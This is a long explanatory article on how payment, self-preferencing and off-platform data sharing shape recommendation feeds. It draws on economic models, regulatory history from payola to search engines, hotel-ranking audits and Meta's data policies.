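# Undisclosed commercial influence on recommendation feeds: paid placement, data sharing and transparency duties

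## What is a recommendation feed, and what counts as hidden commercial influence on it?

A recommendation feed is a stream of items (videos, posts, songs, products) that a platform shows to a user who has not typed a query. The software that selects and orders the items is called a recommender system. TikTok, Instagram, YouTube, Spotify and Amazon all run such systems, and the companies behind them earn money from advertisers, sellers, subscribers or a mix of these. Commercial influence on a feed is any effect that this money, or data shared between companies, has on which items a user sees and in what order. The influence is hidden when the user gets no usable notice of it.

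In an invented but ordinary example, a user opens a video app that also has a shop and scrolls past ten items: a friend's holiday clip, a stranger's pasta recipe, an advertisement for trainers labelled "Sponsored", thirty seconds of a song by a new band, a make-up tutorial whose presenter praises a particular face serum, a rice cooker from an outside seller, a news clip, a phone charger from the platform's own brand, a video on treating runner's knee, and a comedy sketch.

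Only the trainers carry a label, but the band's record company may have accepted a lower royalty in return for more plays, and the serum's maker may have paid the presenter. The rice cooker's seller may pay the platform a higher commission than its rivals do. The charger may rank well because the platform owns the brand, and the knee video may be there because a pharmacy's website passed on what the user bought last week. Or all nine may be there only because the software predicted that this user would like them, and the screen would look the same. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) makes the general point that users and the businesses that depend on the platform often cannot observe whether an item's prominence reflects relevance, payment or the platform's preference for its own products.

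### How a platform assembles a feed

*TGR* (2026), a paper on industrial recommender systems, reports that large platforms have built their feeds as a cascade of stages for about a decade. Running a platform's best model over millions of posts each time someone opens the app would take too much computation, so a method that needs little computation picks a shortlist and one that needs more puts it in order. The For You feed on X, formerly Twitter, is a good example because X (2026) has published code for it and a description of each step.

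The first step gathers candidates. X takes recent posts from accounts the user follows, then uses a similarity search to add posts from other accounts. The search represents the user's history and each post as lists of numbers and keeps the posts that match the history most closely. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts by blocked authors and anything the user has already seen. Payment can influence this step without changing the ranking. A platform could add a paying seller's goods to the pool or leave out a non-paying seller's, and the ranking step can't recommend an item that isn't in the pool.

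Commercial aims can also shape the search for items to recommend. *OneTrans-V2* (2026), a paper from the e-commerce recommendation team at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, describes a shopping recommender that predicts what kind of interaction is coming, then generates items to fit. This lets business objectives steer which items it generates. The value of goods sold rose by 9.74% when ByteDance deployed the system, but that figure covers the whole redesign and does not show how much the steering contributed.

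Next, a model predicts how the user will respond to each candidate. X's model estimates the probability of fifteen actions, from liking and replying to muting the author and reporting the post. The platform chooses which responses to predict (a shop will care more about purchases than likes) and which data to use, and either choice can have a commercial motive. The platform then combines the predictions into one score, with positive weights for actions such as likes and negative weights for actions such as blocks. X's formula has no term for money, but another platform could add one, such as the commission on a sale. The weights are a business decision in either case.

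Re-ranking adjusts the scored list. X, for example, lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly and changes the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow. A platform could use the same step to raise its own products, or a partner's, by any amount.

Advertisements usually come last, from a separate system that places them between organic items, which the platform shows without being paid to. On Instagram, for example, Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* covers posts from accounts the user follows, and its *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* covers suggested posts. Meta notes in both documents that the advertisements in the same feed come from neither system. X's owner, Elon Musk, promised in January 2026 to publish the code behind both advertising and organic posts, as PPC Land reported in *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X added a module for inserting and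 positioning advertisements in its May release.

Advertising can also influence which organic items a platform recommends. Zhang, Sarpe and Gionis (2025), in *Efficient and Practical Approximation Algorithms for Advertising in Content Feeds*, work out where to insert advertisements to win, for example, the most clicks. They assume that an advertisement can only follow a relevant organic item and that users' attention falls with each item they consume. Under those assumptions, the organic items determine where advertisements can go, so a platform has a reason to choose organic items with advertisements in mind. Franck and Peitz list "advertising inventory generation" as a recommendation objective in its own right. *TGR* lists several newer systems in which one generative model both gathers and ranks items, so an outsider may not be able to trace a commercial aim to a separate component.

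### Five cases, by who pays whom

Disclosure here means telling users about a commercial influence clearly enough, and close enough to the item, that they can take it into account. In a 2002 letter on search engines, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wanted people to know when they were being solicited, "as opposed to being impartially informed". The disclosure needed for this depends on where the money goes.

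The trainers are a formal advertisement because their maker paid the platform specifically to show them. This is the easy case, since the platform has all the relevant facts and the user needs to know only that the item is an advertisement and who paid for it.

The song and the rice cooker may be examples of paid ranking, in which a seller or rights holder gives the platform money, a commission or a discount in return for a higher position or a better chance of recommendation. For the influence to be disclosed, the user would have to learn that payment raised this item's place, which is hard to arrange. Suppose a discount raises the song's chance of appearing in a given slot from 2% to 3%. Two out of every three appearances would have happened without the discount, and nobody can tell which two. A general notice that some record companies give discounts would be true but would tell the listener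 nothing about this song. A label on every song in the scheme would tell the listener more, but it would also mark many plays that the discount did not cause.

With creator-paid content, a brand pays or rewards a presenter for praising its serum, and the platform receives nothing for showing the video. The user would need to know that the presenter got something, and from which brand, but often only the brand and the presenter know that. The recommender system may then spread the video for ordinary reasons, such as people watching it to the end, without anyone having paid for its ranking.

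The charger's place in the feed may not involve any payment. The platform may instead be self-preferencing, which means favouring its own products or services in its ranking. Economists have studied this practice a fair amount, and *Recommender systems and competitive harm* (Pires et al., 2025) cites six empirical papers from 2018 to 2024. A brand name on the charger would show the user who owns it, but not the more important fact that ownership moved it up the feed.

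American broadcasting ran into the same difficulty, as Kielbowicz and Lawson (2004) recount in *Unmasking Hidden Commercials in Broadcasting*. Dick Clark, host of the television show *American Bandstand*, took no money from outside firms to promote songs, but he had stakes in music companies that gained when he featured their records. In 1961 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, proposed that stations disclose on air any financial interest they had in what they promoted. Broadcasters ridiculed the idea. One law firm asked whether a station would have to announce that its janitor owned shares in AT&T if a comedian did a telephone routine. The proposal failed. Congressional investigators could count how often Clark played the records he had a stake in, though statisticians disagreed about what the counts proved. A single user of a feed cannot make a similar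 count, because platforms make a different selection for each individual, as Vicinanza observes.

The platform may have recommended the knee video because of off-platform data, which is information it receives from data brokers or about a person's activity on other sites and apps. It can use this data for profiling, which means automatically predicting things about a person, such as their interests. Söderlund, Engström and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating high-reach AI*, note that linking behaviour on a site with purchases, location, browsing history and searches can reveal traits that the user never meant to share. If nobody paid for the video to appear, the label "Sponsored" would be false. To recognise the influence, the user would have to know what data the platform received, who supplied it, and that it affected this recommendation. A commercially influenced recommendation can still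 be relevant, and the video may be just what someone with a sore knee wants.

### Where ordinary commercial design ends

Every commercial feed serves the company that runs it. Söderlund and colleagues cite an interview study of news recommendation in China, which found that traffic, engagement and advertising revenue motivated the decision to personalise. Maximilian Gahntz and Claire Pershan, in Verfassungsblog's *Action Recommended* (2023), call it a truism that platforms optimise for engagement, and want platforms to disclose which metrics they use. If serving the company were enough to count as hidden influence, every item in every feed would need the same warning, which would make the warning useless.

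On one view, commercial influence is hidden when a payment, an ownership stake or a transfer of personal data changes what happens to particular items or users, and users get no notice. Maximising viewing time would not count, because the platform applies one rule to all videos, whoever made them. Franck and Peitz instead start from independent advice and contrast it with fifteen other objectives, including engagement, retention and sponsored recommendation. By that standard, maximising viewing time can also pull a feed away from what a disinterested adviser would suggest.

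A system can also pass the "one rule for all" test and still rank sellers higher for paying more. Suppose two rice cookers cost €100 each and the user is equally likely to buy either, but one seller pays a 15% commission and the other 5%. A system that maximises the platform's expected income will put the 15% cooker on top, even though it applies the same rule to all sellers and nobody made a deal about placement. This seems better described as paid ranking, though some would call it ordinary design, because the user is missing the same information as if the seller had bought the position.

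Users' expectations don't settle what counts as hidden influence either. FTC staff could argue in 2002 that consumers might reasonably take a paid search result for an impartial one, because search engines had historically ranked by relevance. The baseline for a feed is much less clear, because the user asked no question and people may have quite different ideas of what a feed is for.

### Radio and early search engines

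Radio faced this problem before recommendation feeds did, in the form of payola, which is unreported payment for airplay. Kielbowicz and Lawson write that in the 1950s promoters paid disc jockeys anything from several dollars to hundreds of dollars a song, and that some disc jockeys more than doubled their salaries. US law had required stations to announce paid material since 1927, but the regulator did little about music payola until investigations in 1959 and 1960 made the practice notorious. Congress then extended the disclosure duty to people further up the chain of production, who could insert paid promotion without the station's knowledge. The rules allowed sponsored material and aimed only to tell the audience when someone was trying to persuade it, and who. That aim survives in the FCC's *In the Matter of iHeartMedia, Inc* (2026), which settled an investigation into whether a large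 radio company gave artists extra airplay for performing at its events. The company denied any such trade and admitted no violation. In *FCC Consent Decree With iHeart Discusses how Exchanging Airplay for Discounts*, Oxenford (2026), a broadcasting lawyer, interprets the settlement to mean that a station must make an announcement if a band performs in return for airplay, but not if airplay arises naturally around a concert. Reidel (2010), in *The FCC's Anti-Payola Enforcement*, describes a line of work by economists, beginning with Ronald Coase, that would allow payola without disclosure and considers its effects on markets generally benign.

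Search engines repeated the pattern around 2001. Paid placement bought a higher position in the results, much as paid ranking does in a feed. Paid inclusion bought entry to the index from which results are drawn, or faster or deeper coverage in it. After the campaign group Commercial Alert complained about seven companies, FTC staff asked for clear labels on paid placement and an explanation of paid inclusion, with prominent disclosure wherever paid inclusion distorted rankings. Eleven of the companies' twelve sites already separated paid results from the rest, but some used vague headings such as "Featured Listings" or "Spotlight", and the staff thought that none of the companies using paid inclusion explained it adequately. Disclosure was meant to distinguish solicitation from impartial results and to help people choose a search engine. The survey evidence in the staff's letter only partly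 supports the second aim. In a Consumers Union poll, 60% of US internet users had not heard that some engines took fees for prominence, and 80% called disclosure important once they knew. Yet only 30% said that a clear notice would make them less likely to use an engine, while 56% said it would make no difference. The staff recommended no formal action against the companies. A journalist who had covered the industry since 1996 later complained, in Search Engine Land's *A Letter To The FTC Regarding Search Engine Disclosure Compliance*, that the agency seemed not to be enforcing its own guidelines.

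## How does payment change what a feed shows?

Payment can change a feed in two ways. An advertiser can win an auction for a slot reserved for ads, or a seller can make a payment that raises its item's score in the organic ranking. Platforms normally label auctioned slots, but users may see no sign that a payment raised an item's organic score.

### Auctions for reserved slots

Each time Meta has a chance to show someone an advertisement, it runs an auction among the advertisements aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

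Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the result it wants, such as a sale. The estimated action rate is the probability that this user will produce that result. The quality score reflects things like the image, the text and how often people hide the advertisement.

Suppose a shoe company bids €10 per sale and a meal-kit company bids €4, and the platform estimates the chance of a sale at 0.5% for the shoes and 2% for the meal kit. Multiplying each bid by its probability gives €0.05 for the shoes and €0.08 for the meal kit. If each advertisement also has a quality score worth €0.01, the totals are €0.06 and €0.09, and the meal kit wins even though its bid is less than half the shoe company's. But if users like the shoe advertisement much more and its quality score is worth €0.05, the shoes win with €0.10.

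Instagram also tells its users that the highest bidder does not always win. *Conversion-Based Dynamic-Creative-Optimization in Native Advertising* (2022) describes a simpler auction at Yahoo, which scores each advertisement at roughly its bid times its predicted click rate. This ranks advertisements by expected revenue alone, so users' dislike of an advertisement matters only if it reduces clicks.

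Even the advertiser knows little about why its ad won the auction. Imana and colleagues point out that Meta's machine learning controls all three values in the formula, including the bid. The advertiser usually sets a budget, and the platform then bids for each user on the advertiser's behalf without reporting the individual bids.

The auction determines which advertisement appears, but the platform must also decide how many to show. *Constraint-Aware Generative Re-ranking for Multi-Objective Optimization in Advertising Feeds* (2026) describes a system that scores a whole page at once. It adds expected income and engagement, then subtracts a penalty for exposure to advertisements. It also caps the number of advertisements, for example at two per page, and sets a minimum distance between them. For the user, each advertisement in such a feed moves the organic items below it down one place.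 Those items stay in the same order unless the platform also chose them with advertisements in mind.

### Payment inside the organic score

A platform can instead add money to the score that orders the organic items. The simplest version is:

Score = relevance + weight × platform revenue

In this example, a platform can recommend three rice cookers from outside sellers. Relevance is the user's benefit from buying a cooker, in euros, minus the price. Platform revenue is the commission on the sale.

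| Rice cooker | Benefit to user | Commission | Score at weight 0 | Score at weight 0.6 | Score at weight 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €10 | €1 | 10.0 | 10.6 | 11.2 |
| B | €9 | €3 | 9.0 | 10.8 | 12.6 |
| C | €6 | €6 | 6.0 | 9.6 | 13.2 |

At a weight of zero, the order is A, B, C. Cooker B overtakes A once the weight passes 0.5, and at 1.2 the order is C, B, A. If the user buys whatever is on top, a weight of 0.6 costs the user €1 and earns the platform an extra €2, while a weight of 1.2 costs the user €4 and earns the platform an extra €5. The user therefore loses more for each extra euro the platform earns as the bias grows. Moving from A to B costs the user €0.50 per extra euro, and moving from B to C costs €1.

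A user who compares all three cookers and buys A anyway loses only some time. Comparing every item is plausible with three, but most lists are much longer. *Algorithmic Search and Recommender Systems in the Digital Services Act* (Budzinski and Karg, 2022) reports that most users notice only the first four or five results or recommendations and in practice choose among those.

One reason a platform might not set the weight as high as possible is that people can stop buying. Jannach and Adomavicius (2017), in *Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems*, simulated a shop that recommends the ten most profitable items above a minimum predicted rating. When the simulated users might buy nothing, a list ordered purely by predicted rating earned an average profit of 1.30 per user. Lowering the minimum to 4.5 raised profit because it let in more profitable items. Below 4.5 profit fell again,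 and *Beyond Personalization* (2019), which discusses the same simulations, explains that higher margins could no longer make up for the rapidly falling chance of a purchase. Every setting that took account of profit still earned more than the list that ignored it, so in this simulation at least, the risk of losing sales limits the bias but doesn't remove it.

A platform may also set the weight on revenue to meet an income target. In experiments on one day of data from LinkedIn's feed, *Ranking with Multiple Objectives* (2024) scores organic items on relevance alone and advertisements on both relevance and revenue, then ranks them together. The researchers adjust the weight on revenue until total income is close to the target. They then bar advertisements from first place and allow at most four in the top ten. Because these are formal advertisements, the example also shows that a platform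 can combine the two routes by using a blended score to place them.

Leaving payment out of the formula does not make a ranking neutral. In *Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) consider a score equal to an item's value to the user minus some multiple of its price. If the multiple is one, the system ranks items by what the user gains after paying, and if it is zero, the system ignores price. Suppose one cooker is worth €80 to the user and costs €60, while another is worth €85 and costs €75. The first rule favours the €60 cooker because it leaves the user €20 better off rather than €10, but the second favours the €75 cooker because it is worth more to the user. Franck and Peitz show that, if all sellers have the same costs, ignoring price amounts to giving buyers' and sellers' gains equal weight. A platform that takes a percentage of each sale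 would also earn more from the €75 cooker.

### Sponsored results in online shops

Amazon mixes sponsored and organic results in the same lists, which lets outsiders compare them. For *Sponsored is the New Organic* (2024), Abhisek Dash and colleagues simulated 4,800 Amazon searches in four countries and collected about 2 million organic and 638,000 sponsored results. Products that ranked below 100th place organically appeared as sponsored results ahead of the top organic ones on the first page. The top sponsored results were also usually more expensive and of poorer quality than the top organic results.

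The audit shows that payment can place a product above a great many others. It can't show how many shoppers bought something worse as a result, because the searches were simulated. Organic rank is also a convenient but not neutral benchmark, because it reflects Amazon's own judgement of which products belong at the top.

Some products in sponsored slots belong to the platform. *Agentic AI* (2026) cites an audit by Dash and colleagues, which found that Amazon's recommender systems favour its own brands over comparable products from outside sellers. The audit examined the related items shown beside a product, which are closer to a feed than search results are, and found more bias towards Amazon's brands in the sponsored recommendations than in the organic ones. The FTC and 17 states sued Amazon in September 2023, alleging that it also biased search results towards its own products over ones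 it knew to be better (*Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, 2023).

When a platform's own brand occupies a sponsored slot, any payment stays within the company, so having to bid restrains it less than it would an outside seller. *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026), from the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, reports a survey in which almost 30% of firms selling through online marketplaces said the platform favoured its own products. Almost two thirds of those firms said the platform ranked its products artificially high. The next most common complaint described a similar advantage to the one in sponsored slots: sellers had to pay extra for promotion while the platform did not. These are sellers' impressions, and the authority adds that a platform's product may rank first because it is the cheapest.

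### Commission on travel sites

The best evidence on payment as a factor in organic rankings comes from hotel booking. Hotel lists are search results, so they are not strictly feeds, but Booking.com calls its search results a recommendation system. Outsiders can also study them by repeating a search across many cities and counting what appears.

Booking.com uses both routes. According to its page *How we work*, updated in May 2025, the default order ("Our top picks") depends mainly on how many people click on a property, book it and keep the booking. The order can also depend on the commission, how quickly the property pays it, and whether the property belongs to the Preferred Partner Program, whose members pay a higher commission. A thumbs-up badge marks these members, and an "Ad" badge marks placements that a property has bought. The page does not give the size of any of these effects.

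Ranking results partly by commission is common and fairly old. MoneySavingExpert (2019) found that at least eight major booking sites might rank hotels higher in return for commission. The sites' notices suggested different formulas. According to Travolution's *Site issues warning to travel bookers to be aware of practice*, Agoda warned that commission affected the order of results. Ebookers said it used commission to decide between properties "with a similar offer". If "similar" means nearly equal, Ebookers' rule would leave the three rice cookers in the order A, B, C, because their benefits to the user differ, whereas a formula that gives weight to revenue could reverse that order.

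The Danish authority audited a large travel site for *Do Ranking Boosts Harm Consumers and Competition?* (2023) to find out how much payment matters. The data is from autumn 2020, when its software ran 785 searches across 68 cities and recorded 47,673 hotels, using a browser without cookies to avoid personalised results. Hotels could buy a permanent boost by joining a partner programme with a higher commission, or a temporary boost that they could switch on and off. Both raised the hotel's organic score. The authority distinguishes these boosts from auctioned top spots, which a hotel can take regardless of its score.

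About 37% of all hotels had a permanent boost, but these hotels accounted for 85.5% of first-page listings, and for 94.6% in the cities with the most hotels. Temporary boosts were rarer, at 4.3% of hotels and 11.8% of first-page listings.

These shares overstate what the boosts achieved, because hotels that were already popular were more likely to buy permanent ones. The authority therefore estimated the effect of boosts while holding price, review score, number of reviews and other features constant. An average hotel in a large city would rank 397th without a boost and 114th with both kinds, which would move it from page 16 to page 5 at 25 results per page. Boosts presumably matter most for hotels that were already close to the first page. The authority says its estimates may be biased because it could not observe everything the site used, such as clicks.

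Boosts also compete with lower prices, which users would prefer. In an online choice experiment, the authority found that a boost raised demand for a hotel room about four times as much as a discount did. A hotel with money to spend on attracting guests would therefore do better to buy a boost than to offer a discount. As the authority pointed out in its 2026 note, if every hotel buys a similar boost, the original order more or less returns, but they all pay a higher commission.

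### Boosted posts and "heated" videos

On social media, a shop or creator can pay to boost an existing post. On Instagram, this turns the post into an advertisement, adds a "Sponsored" label and enters it in the ad auction. But the views and likes it collects can stay on the post after the payment ends. If a recommender system counts them, the payment could still help the post get recommended after the label is gone.

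A subscription can also raise a post's organic score. The ranking code that Twitter published in March 2023 multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by four for their followers and by two for everyone else. A subscriber's post that scored 0.3 before the boost would thus have ranked above a non-subscriber's post that scored 0.5, even for users who didn't follow the subscriber. The formula in X's 2026 release has no term for payment.

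Staff can also promote a video by hand. Emily Baker-White reported in Forbes in January 2023 that employees of TikTok and ByteDance could push chosen videos into users' For You feeds until they reached a certain number of views. Employees called this "heating", and viewers saw no label on heated videos. The company had used it to attract influencers and brands by raising their view counts, and some employees had heated their own or their friends' videos against company rules.

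According to an internal TikTok document, heated videos accounted for around 1% to 2% of all daily video views. TikTok told Forbes that it promoted some videos to diversify what people saw and to introduce celebrities and new creators. It said these made up about 0.002% of videos in US For You feeds. If TikTok's figure counts distinct videos, both figures could be right, but only if the average heated video got 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video. If it counts appearances in feeds, the two figures differ widely. Both are almost four years old, so neither shows how much heating TikTok does today.

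Heating fits neither formula well, because the placement may be unpaid and the platform may hope for a later partnership rather than immediate income. It is still commercial influence when the purpose is to win over a brand.

### Why a ranking rarely reveals its purpose

Payment is only one reason a platform may move an item up. Franck and Peitz give the following full list of objectives in *Recommendation Power*.

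| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Independent advice |
| Immediate gains | Income from other firms' sales; income from the platform's own offers; extracting more value from users; sponsored recommendation; creating space for advertisements; learning users' preferences |
| Future gains | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand for operational reasons; making others depend on the platform's ecosystem; preserving the platform's position as a gateway |
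| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion on behalf of third parties; ideological and social influence; welfare and public interest; platform integrity and safety |

The commission on a rice cooker counts as income from other firms' sales, and a paid slot counts as sponsored recommendation. Heating, in which an app's staff boost chosen videos, could be sponsored recommendation, an attempt to keep popular creators on the app, or both.

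Franck and Peitz argue that outsiders cannot always infer a design's objective from what they observe about it. For example, Booking.com may give preference to hotels in its Genius programme, whose members offer discounts, on the grounds that joining suggests a hotel understands service and convenience. That could be true, and users do like discounts, but the programme may also bring guests back to Booking.com rather than to the hotel's own website. The same ranking rule would serve relevance, retention and the platform's position as a gateway, so the list would look the same whichever of these was the aim.

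ZEW's *Hotels Get Worse Rankings When Listed Cheaper on Other Websites* summarises research on another case, in which hotels got worse positions in a travel site's recommended results if they charged less on another platform or on their own website. The site may be punishing hotels for undercutting it, but a system that simply predicts bookings could produce the same pattern, since people who find a lower price elsewhere will book there, and the hotel will then seem unpopular on the site. Either way, the user misses a hotel that is available at a lower price, and the likely reason is the site's income.

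A difference in ranking doesn't prove a motive or harm. In their October paper, Franck and Peitz separate four questions: how visible each offer was and how this affected choices; what the ranking would otherwise have been; why the platform treated the offers differently; and whether users or competition suffered. The Danish audit partly answers the first two for one travel site. It can't answer the last, because nobody outside the company knows how well the unboosted ranking matched what guests wanted.

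### When biased recommendations harm users

Economists have modelled biased intermediaries for at least fifteen years, and in their models bias does not always make users worse off. The effect on users depends largely on how sellers respond.

Andrei Hagiu and Bruno Jullien, in their 2011 paper *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, study an intermediary that sends shoppers past a store they don't especially want on the way to one they do. Shoppers dislike this, so fewer of them come, but each visit may bring in more money. Because shoppers can stay away, the intermediary diverts them only up to the point where the extra income per visit no longer covers the lost visits. Diversion can also change the prices stores set, which gives the intermediary a second reason to divert shoppers.

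In *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012), Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani consider an adviser who earns commissions but also cares somewhat about whether the product suits the customer. A seller with lower production costs can afford a higher commission, so commissions tend to steer customers towards products that are cheaper to supply. Suppose cooker B costs €4 less to make than cooker A, and its seller therefore pays more commission. If a feed ranks B first, the user loses €1 of benefit but production costs fall by €4. The economy gains overall, but the user shares in that gain only if some of it is passed on as a lower price. They also find that capping commissions or requiring advisers to disclose them can have unintended effects on welfare.

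*A Model of Biased Intermediation*, by Alexandre de Cornière and Greg Taylor (2019), draws perhaps the most useful distinction for feeds, between cases where what earns a seller more money also benefits its customers (congruence) and cases where it harms them (conflict). Price creates conflict because a higher price is good for the seller and bad for the buyer. A shop that knows the platform will favour it can charge more, so bias harms users. A free, ad-funded video channel may be a case of congruence, because it earns more by attracting viewers with better videos. A favoured channel then has reason to improve its videos, and viewers can end up better off than with an unbiased ranking. On this view, paid ranking is more worrying in a shopping feed, where sellers set prices, than in a feed of free videos, although a free video can also earn its maker money by being misleading.

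Marc Bourreau and Germain Gaudin apply similar reasoning to subscriptions in *Streaming platform and strategic recommendation bias* (2022). Their platform pays rights holders according to use, so it has a reason to recommend whatever costs it least. The threat of fewer recommendations also pushes rights holders to accept lower royalties, which is relevant to schemes such as Spotify's Discovery Mode. But subscribers pay less for a service that recommends worse music, which limits how far the platform can go.

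Lower fees can leave users better off despite worse recommendations. In a model by Boorsma (2025), a platform gives some users safe suggestions when they would rather discover something new, because this earns it more from advertisers. It lowers their fees enough to leave them better off overall. Lower fees can't justify bias on a service that is already free, unless advertising income pays for improvements that users value.

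Bias can also arise without outside payment. *Inflated Recommendations* (Peitz and Sobolev, 2025) models a single firm that recommends its own product to people with different tastes. Under some conditions, the firm sometimes recommends a purchase that reduces total welfare. Banning such recommendations may help or backfire. The same holds when a seller sets the price and a separate intermediary makes the recommendation.

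These results explain why Franck and Peitz insist on two comparisons. The first compares what users choose today with what they would have chosen under another ranking, with the same sellers and prices. The rice-cooker table makes this comparison, which will always show that bias leaves users worse off. The second lets sellers change their prices, enter the market or leave it in response to the new ranking. The result can then differ, and may even show that bias leaves users better off. The Danish and Amazon audits both describe the market as it was, so neither can establish whether users would be better off if paid ranking disappeared.

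Most of the models rely on users or sellers to punish a platform that goes too far, but there are reasons to doubt that they will. Users can protect themselves by re-sorting a list, and in the Danish authority's *Booking platforms may have helped create growth in the Danish hotel business* (2019), three out of four consumers said they did. Re-sorting helps on a travel site (though Booking.com may still use its default factors to break ties), but a video feed rarely lets people sort by anything as simple as price. Users can switch to a competitor only if one exists, and they must first notice the problem. Budzinski and Karg think users are unlikely to notice when a ranking gets worse gradually, because they would have to keep comparing services, and few people will do that for everyday choices.

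Sellers may be in an even weaker position. Around 70% of Danish hotel and media firms that sell through travel sites or app stores told the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority that they considered it necessary to be on a specific platform. A hotel in that position will probably pay for visibility even if it objects to the price.

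## How do data from outside a platform change what its feed shows?

Someone may see more camping videos because a shop has sent the platform a record of the tent they bought. Businesses share such off-platform data mostly to improve their advertising, but a platform can also use it to choose and order organic items.

### From a shop's website to the feed

Suppose Anna looks at a tent on a camping shop's website. The shop has added a tracking pixel to its pages. This is a short piece of code from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. When Anna opens the page, the code makes her browser send Meta a record of the visit.

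An article on the news pages of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, describes two other ways that data reach Meta. Many phone apps contain Meta's code and send similar records, and a shop's server can send records directly to Meta's server. The records can cover purchases, progress in a game or a visit to a physical shop. A website can also set the pixel to report searches and completed forms, including those of people who have no Facebook account.

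Meta then has to work out whose visit it was. According to Searchen's *META*, a marketing blog post, some of the identifiers are two cookies, fbp and fbc, and fbclid, a code that appears in the web address when someone clicks a link on Facebook or Instagram. A server connection can instead use the email address or phone number that Anna gave at the checkout. The shop usually scrambles these details before sending them, and the platform scrambles its own users' details in the same way and looks for identical results. The match can fail, for example if Anna gave the shop a different email address from the one on her Facebook account.

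If the match succeeds, the platform can also use the visit to predict what Anna will do. For example, the recommender system might have estimated a 4% chance that she would finish a certain camping video and an 8% chance that she would finish a certain baking video. If people who look at tents tend to finish camping videos, the visit might raise the camping estimate to 12% and move that video above the baking one. The visit could also bring in camping posts that would otherwise have missed the shortlist.

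The same visit affects formal advertisements in two ways. It can make Anna eligible for an advertisement, since the shop may want to reach people who looked at a tent and didn't buy it. It can also change which advertisement wins the auction. If a tent-maker bids €10 per sale and the visit raises Anna's estimated chance of buying from 0.5% to 2%, the part of the advertisement's score found by multiplying the bid by that chance rises from €0.05 to €0.20. Meta (2024) lists the advertiser's choice of audience and the auction as steps that apply only to advertisements.

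The shop therefore has much less control over the organic effect. It can pay to show Anna an ad for its own tent, but it can't choose which camping videos the feed recommends to her, and one of them may well be a creator's review of a rival's tent.

### Customer lists and data brokers

A shop can also reach Anna on Facebook even if she has never visited its website. Businesses can share customer lists, such as lists of newsletter subscribers, with Meta, which then shows those people relevant advertisements (The Hacker News, 2026). Suppose the camping shop uploads 10,000 email addresses and 6,000 match Facebook accounts. The shop can now advertise to those 6,000 people, and Anna may be among them because she once gave a cashier her email address.

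The data can also come from a broker, which gathers personal information from many sources, such as loyalty schemes, apps and public records, and combines what seems to belong to the same person. The broker might sort Anna into a group of likely campers and sell access to that group. An advertiser can use the broker's data to decide whom to reach, or the platform can obtain the data itself. Matching works as it does for a customer list, but Anna will find the source of the data much harder to trace, because she may never have heard of the broker.

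Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to platforms' terms, found that Facebook widened its description of off-platform data in December 2025. In *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, Naidu (2025) reports that the new privacy policy added "data providers" as a source and dropped some details of what shapes advertisements and the feed. "Data providers" could include brokers, but the term is too broad to show how much broker data Facebook uses or whether that data affects organic posts.

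### Partner data and AI chats on Facebook and Instagram

Until the summer of 2026, Meta used data from other businesses for advertisements but not for organic posts. A spokesperson told The Verge that only activity on Meta's own apps, such as likes, views and follows, had shaped other content (quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Will Use Your Activity On Other Websites To Personalize Your Feeds*, 2026). In June, Meta announced in *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses* (2026) that it would also use data from other businesses to personalise the feed and its AI assistant's answers. For example, Meta said that someone who had recently bought a tent online might see more Reels, its short videos, about camping. Hutchinson's *Meta will use off-site activity to customize feed and AI responses* (2026) links the change directly to the Meta Pixel.

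The change began in July in the US and several other countries. At launch, it excluded the European region, the UK, Brazil, South Korea and six other countries, according to a spokesperson's statement in Neowin's *Meta will now use data from outside businesses to personalize AI responses*.

Meta stresses that it collects no new data for this purpose and that users can refuse the personalisation, but it removed another control at the same time. eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* (2026) explains that the old setting let users disconnect partner data from their accounts, whereas the remaining one only lets them choose whether Meta may use the data for personalisation. If Anna switches it off, data about her tent should stop affecting her feed, but the shop can still send records about her and Meta can keep them. She also can't allow the data to be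 used for better-targeted advertisements but not for organic posts, because one setting covers both.

Conversations with Meta's AI assistant are another source of data. They come from inside the company, so no outside business has to report them, but a user may still not expect a private question to change their feed. Meta (2025) announced in October that from 16 December it would use these conversations, typed or spoken, to personalise posts and advertisements in most regions. In its example, a chat about hiking might lead to recommendations for hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, or advertisements for boots.

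Meta says it does not use conversations with its assistant about topics such as health, religion, politics or sexual orientation to show people advertisements. This promise doesn't cover organic posts, so someone who asks the assistant about a sore knee could still see more videos about knees, though the promise isn't evidence that this happens.

According to Naidu, Facebook's policy also covers what other people tell the assistant about a user, including messages and content that the user shared with them. Naidu (2025), in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, describes a matching change on Instagram. Anna's friend could tell the assistant about Anna's camping trip without her knowledge, though it is unclear from the policy whether this would affect Anna's own feed.

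| Data about the user | Formal advertisements | Organic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Activity on Meta's own apps | Yes | Yes |
| Activity reported by other businesses | Yes, subject to settings | Since July 2026 in the US and some other countries, subject to settings |
| Customer lists | Yes | Not stated in the June 2026 announcement |
| Conversations with Meta AI | Since December 2025 in most regions, except on listed sensitive topics | Since December 2025 in most regions |

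These are Meta's rules, and TikTok or YouTube may treat similar data differently. Meta also doesn't say in its announcements how many recommendations the outside data changes. The effect could be large for a new user, because the platform knows little about them, and small for someone with fifteen years of likes and follows.

### What advertisers and creators get back

Platforms also give data to advertisers. PPC Land reports that Meta's Ads Manager, the tool businesses use to buy and track advertising, offers more than 350 data points, including the amount spent, the number of times an ad appeared and the cost of each result. Advertisers can break these down by period, place and demographic group, and share them with other companies. They can therefore learn what works on a group of people without learning who is in it.

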